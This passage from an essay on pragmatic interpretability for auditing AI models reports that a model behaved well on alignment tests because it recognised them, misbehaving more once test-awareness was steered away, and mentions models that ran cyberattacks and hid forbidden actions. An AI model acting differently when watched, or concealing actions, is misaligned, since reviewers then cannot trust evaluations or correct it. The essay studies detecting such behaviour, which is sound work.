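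Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers representing the idea of being tested) from the model's activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

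The difference between 0% and 8% could decide whether a reviewer judges a model fit for use, and finding it didn't require a circuit. The 8% is only an estimate, because the subtraction reduced the model's awareness of being tested but didn't remove it. To be confident in the figure, a reviewer would also want to know that subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

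A method that finds fewer problems per hour can still be the right one for a particular review. Suppose each model has one hidden problem. Prompting takes one hour per model and exposes 30% of these problems, while tracing takes ten hours and exposes 60%. In 40 hours, an auditor could prompt 40 models and expect to find 12 problems, or trace four models and find two or three, so a laboratory might prefer the simpler method. But a reviewer with a week to examine one disputed model should choose tracing. These figures are invented, and the real ones will depend on how much of the tracing can be done by agents.

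A different objection to the pragmatic approach comes from *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, which argues that if interpretability must always beat methods that use only outputs, the research that survives will be whatever wins that comparison, even if it explains nothing. The objection has some merit, since scientists often can't predict what a basic discovery will be good for. But it is less persuasive as advice to a reviewer who has to approve or reject a model this month, because that reviewer needs the method that gives the right verdict most often and can leave funding basic science to others.

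Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult. Translating a model's activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

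Lindsey, the first author of the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives two reasons that matter to reviewers. First, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Second, models have misbehaved seriously, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to explain the causes to the public. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking", or on which parts of the context led to its decision. A description in words may be enough to answer the first question, but the second is about causes, so it requires tracing or steering, even if nobody tries to map the whole model.

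Some researchers still expect the full map to prove useful. Cammarata wants researchers to go back to studying networks directly, with agents running experiments on a large scale. He calls his improved version of InceptionV1 the first substantial network he feels he mostly understands, and he reports similar findings in language models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with his company, Goodfire, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest suggests that someone will pay to test the theory, though it isn't evidence that the theory is right.

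Anthropic hasn't entirely dropped the idea of reading a network like a computer program. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues still described this as an ambitious hope for the field, and their study of a one-layer model was a step towards it.

The five medication groups would be a good test of Cammarata's optimism about how readable neurons are. If he is right, someone who reads careful descriptions of the neurons in a group should be able to predict what happens to the model's advice when that group is switched off. ADAG's labels clearly make this possible for only one or two of the groups.
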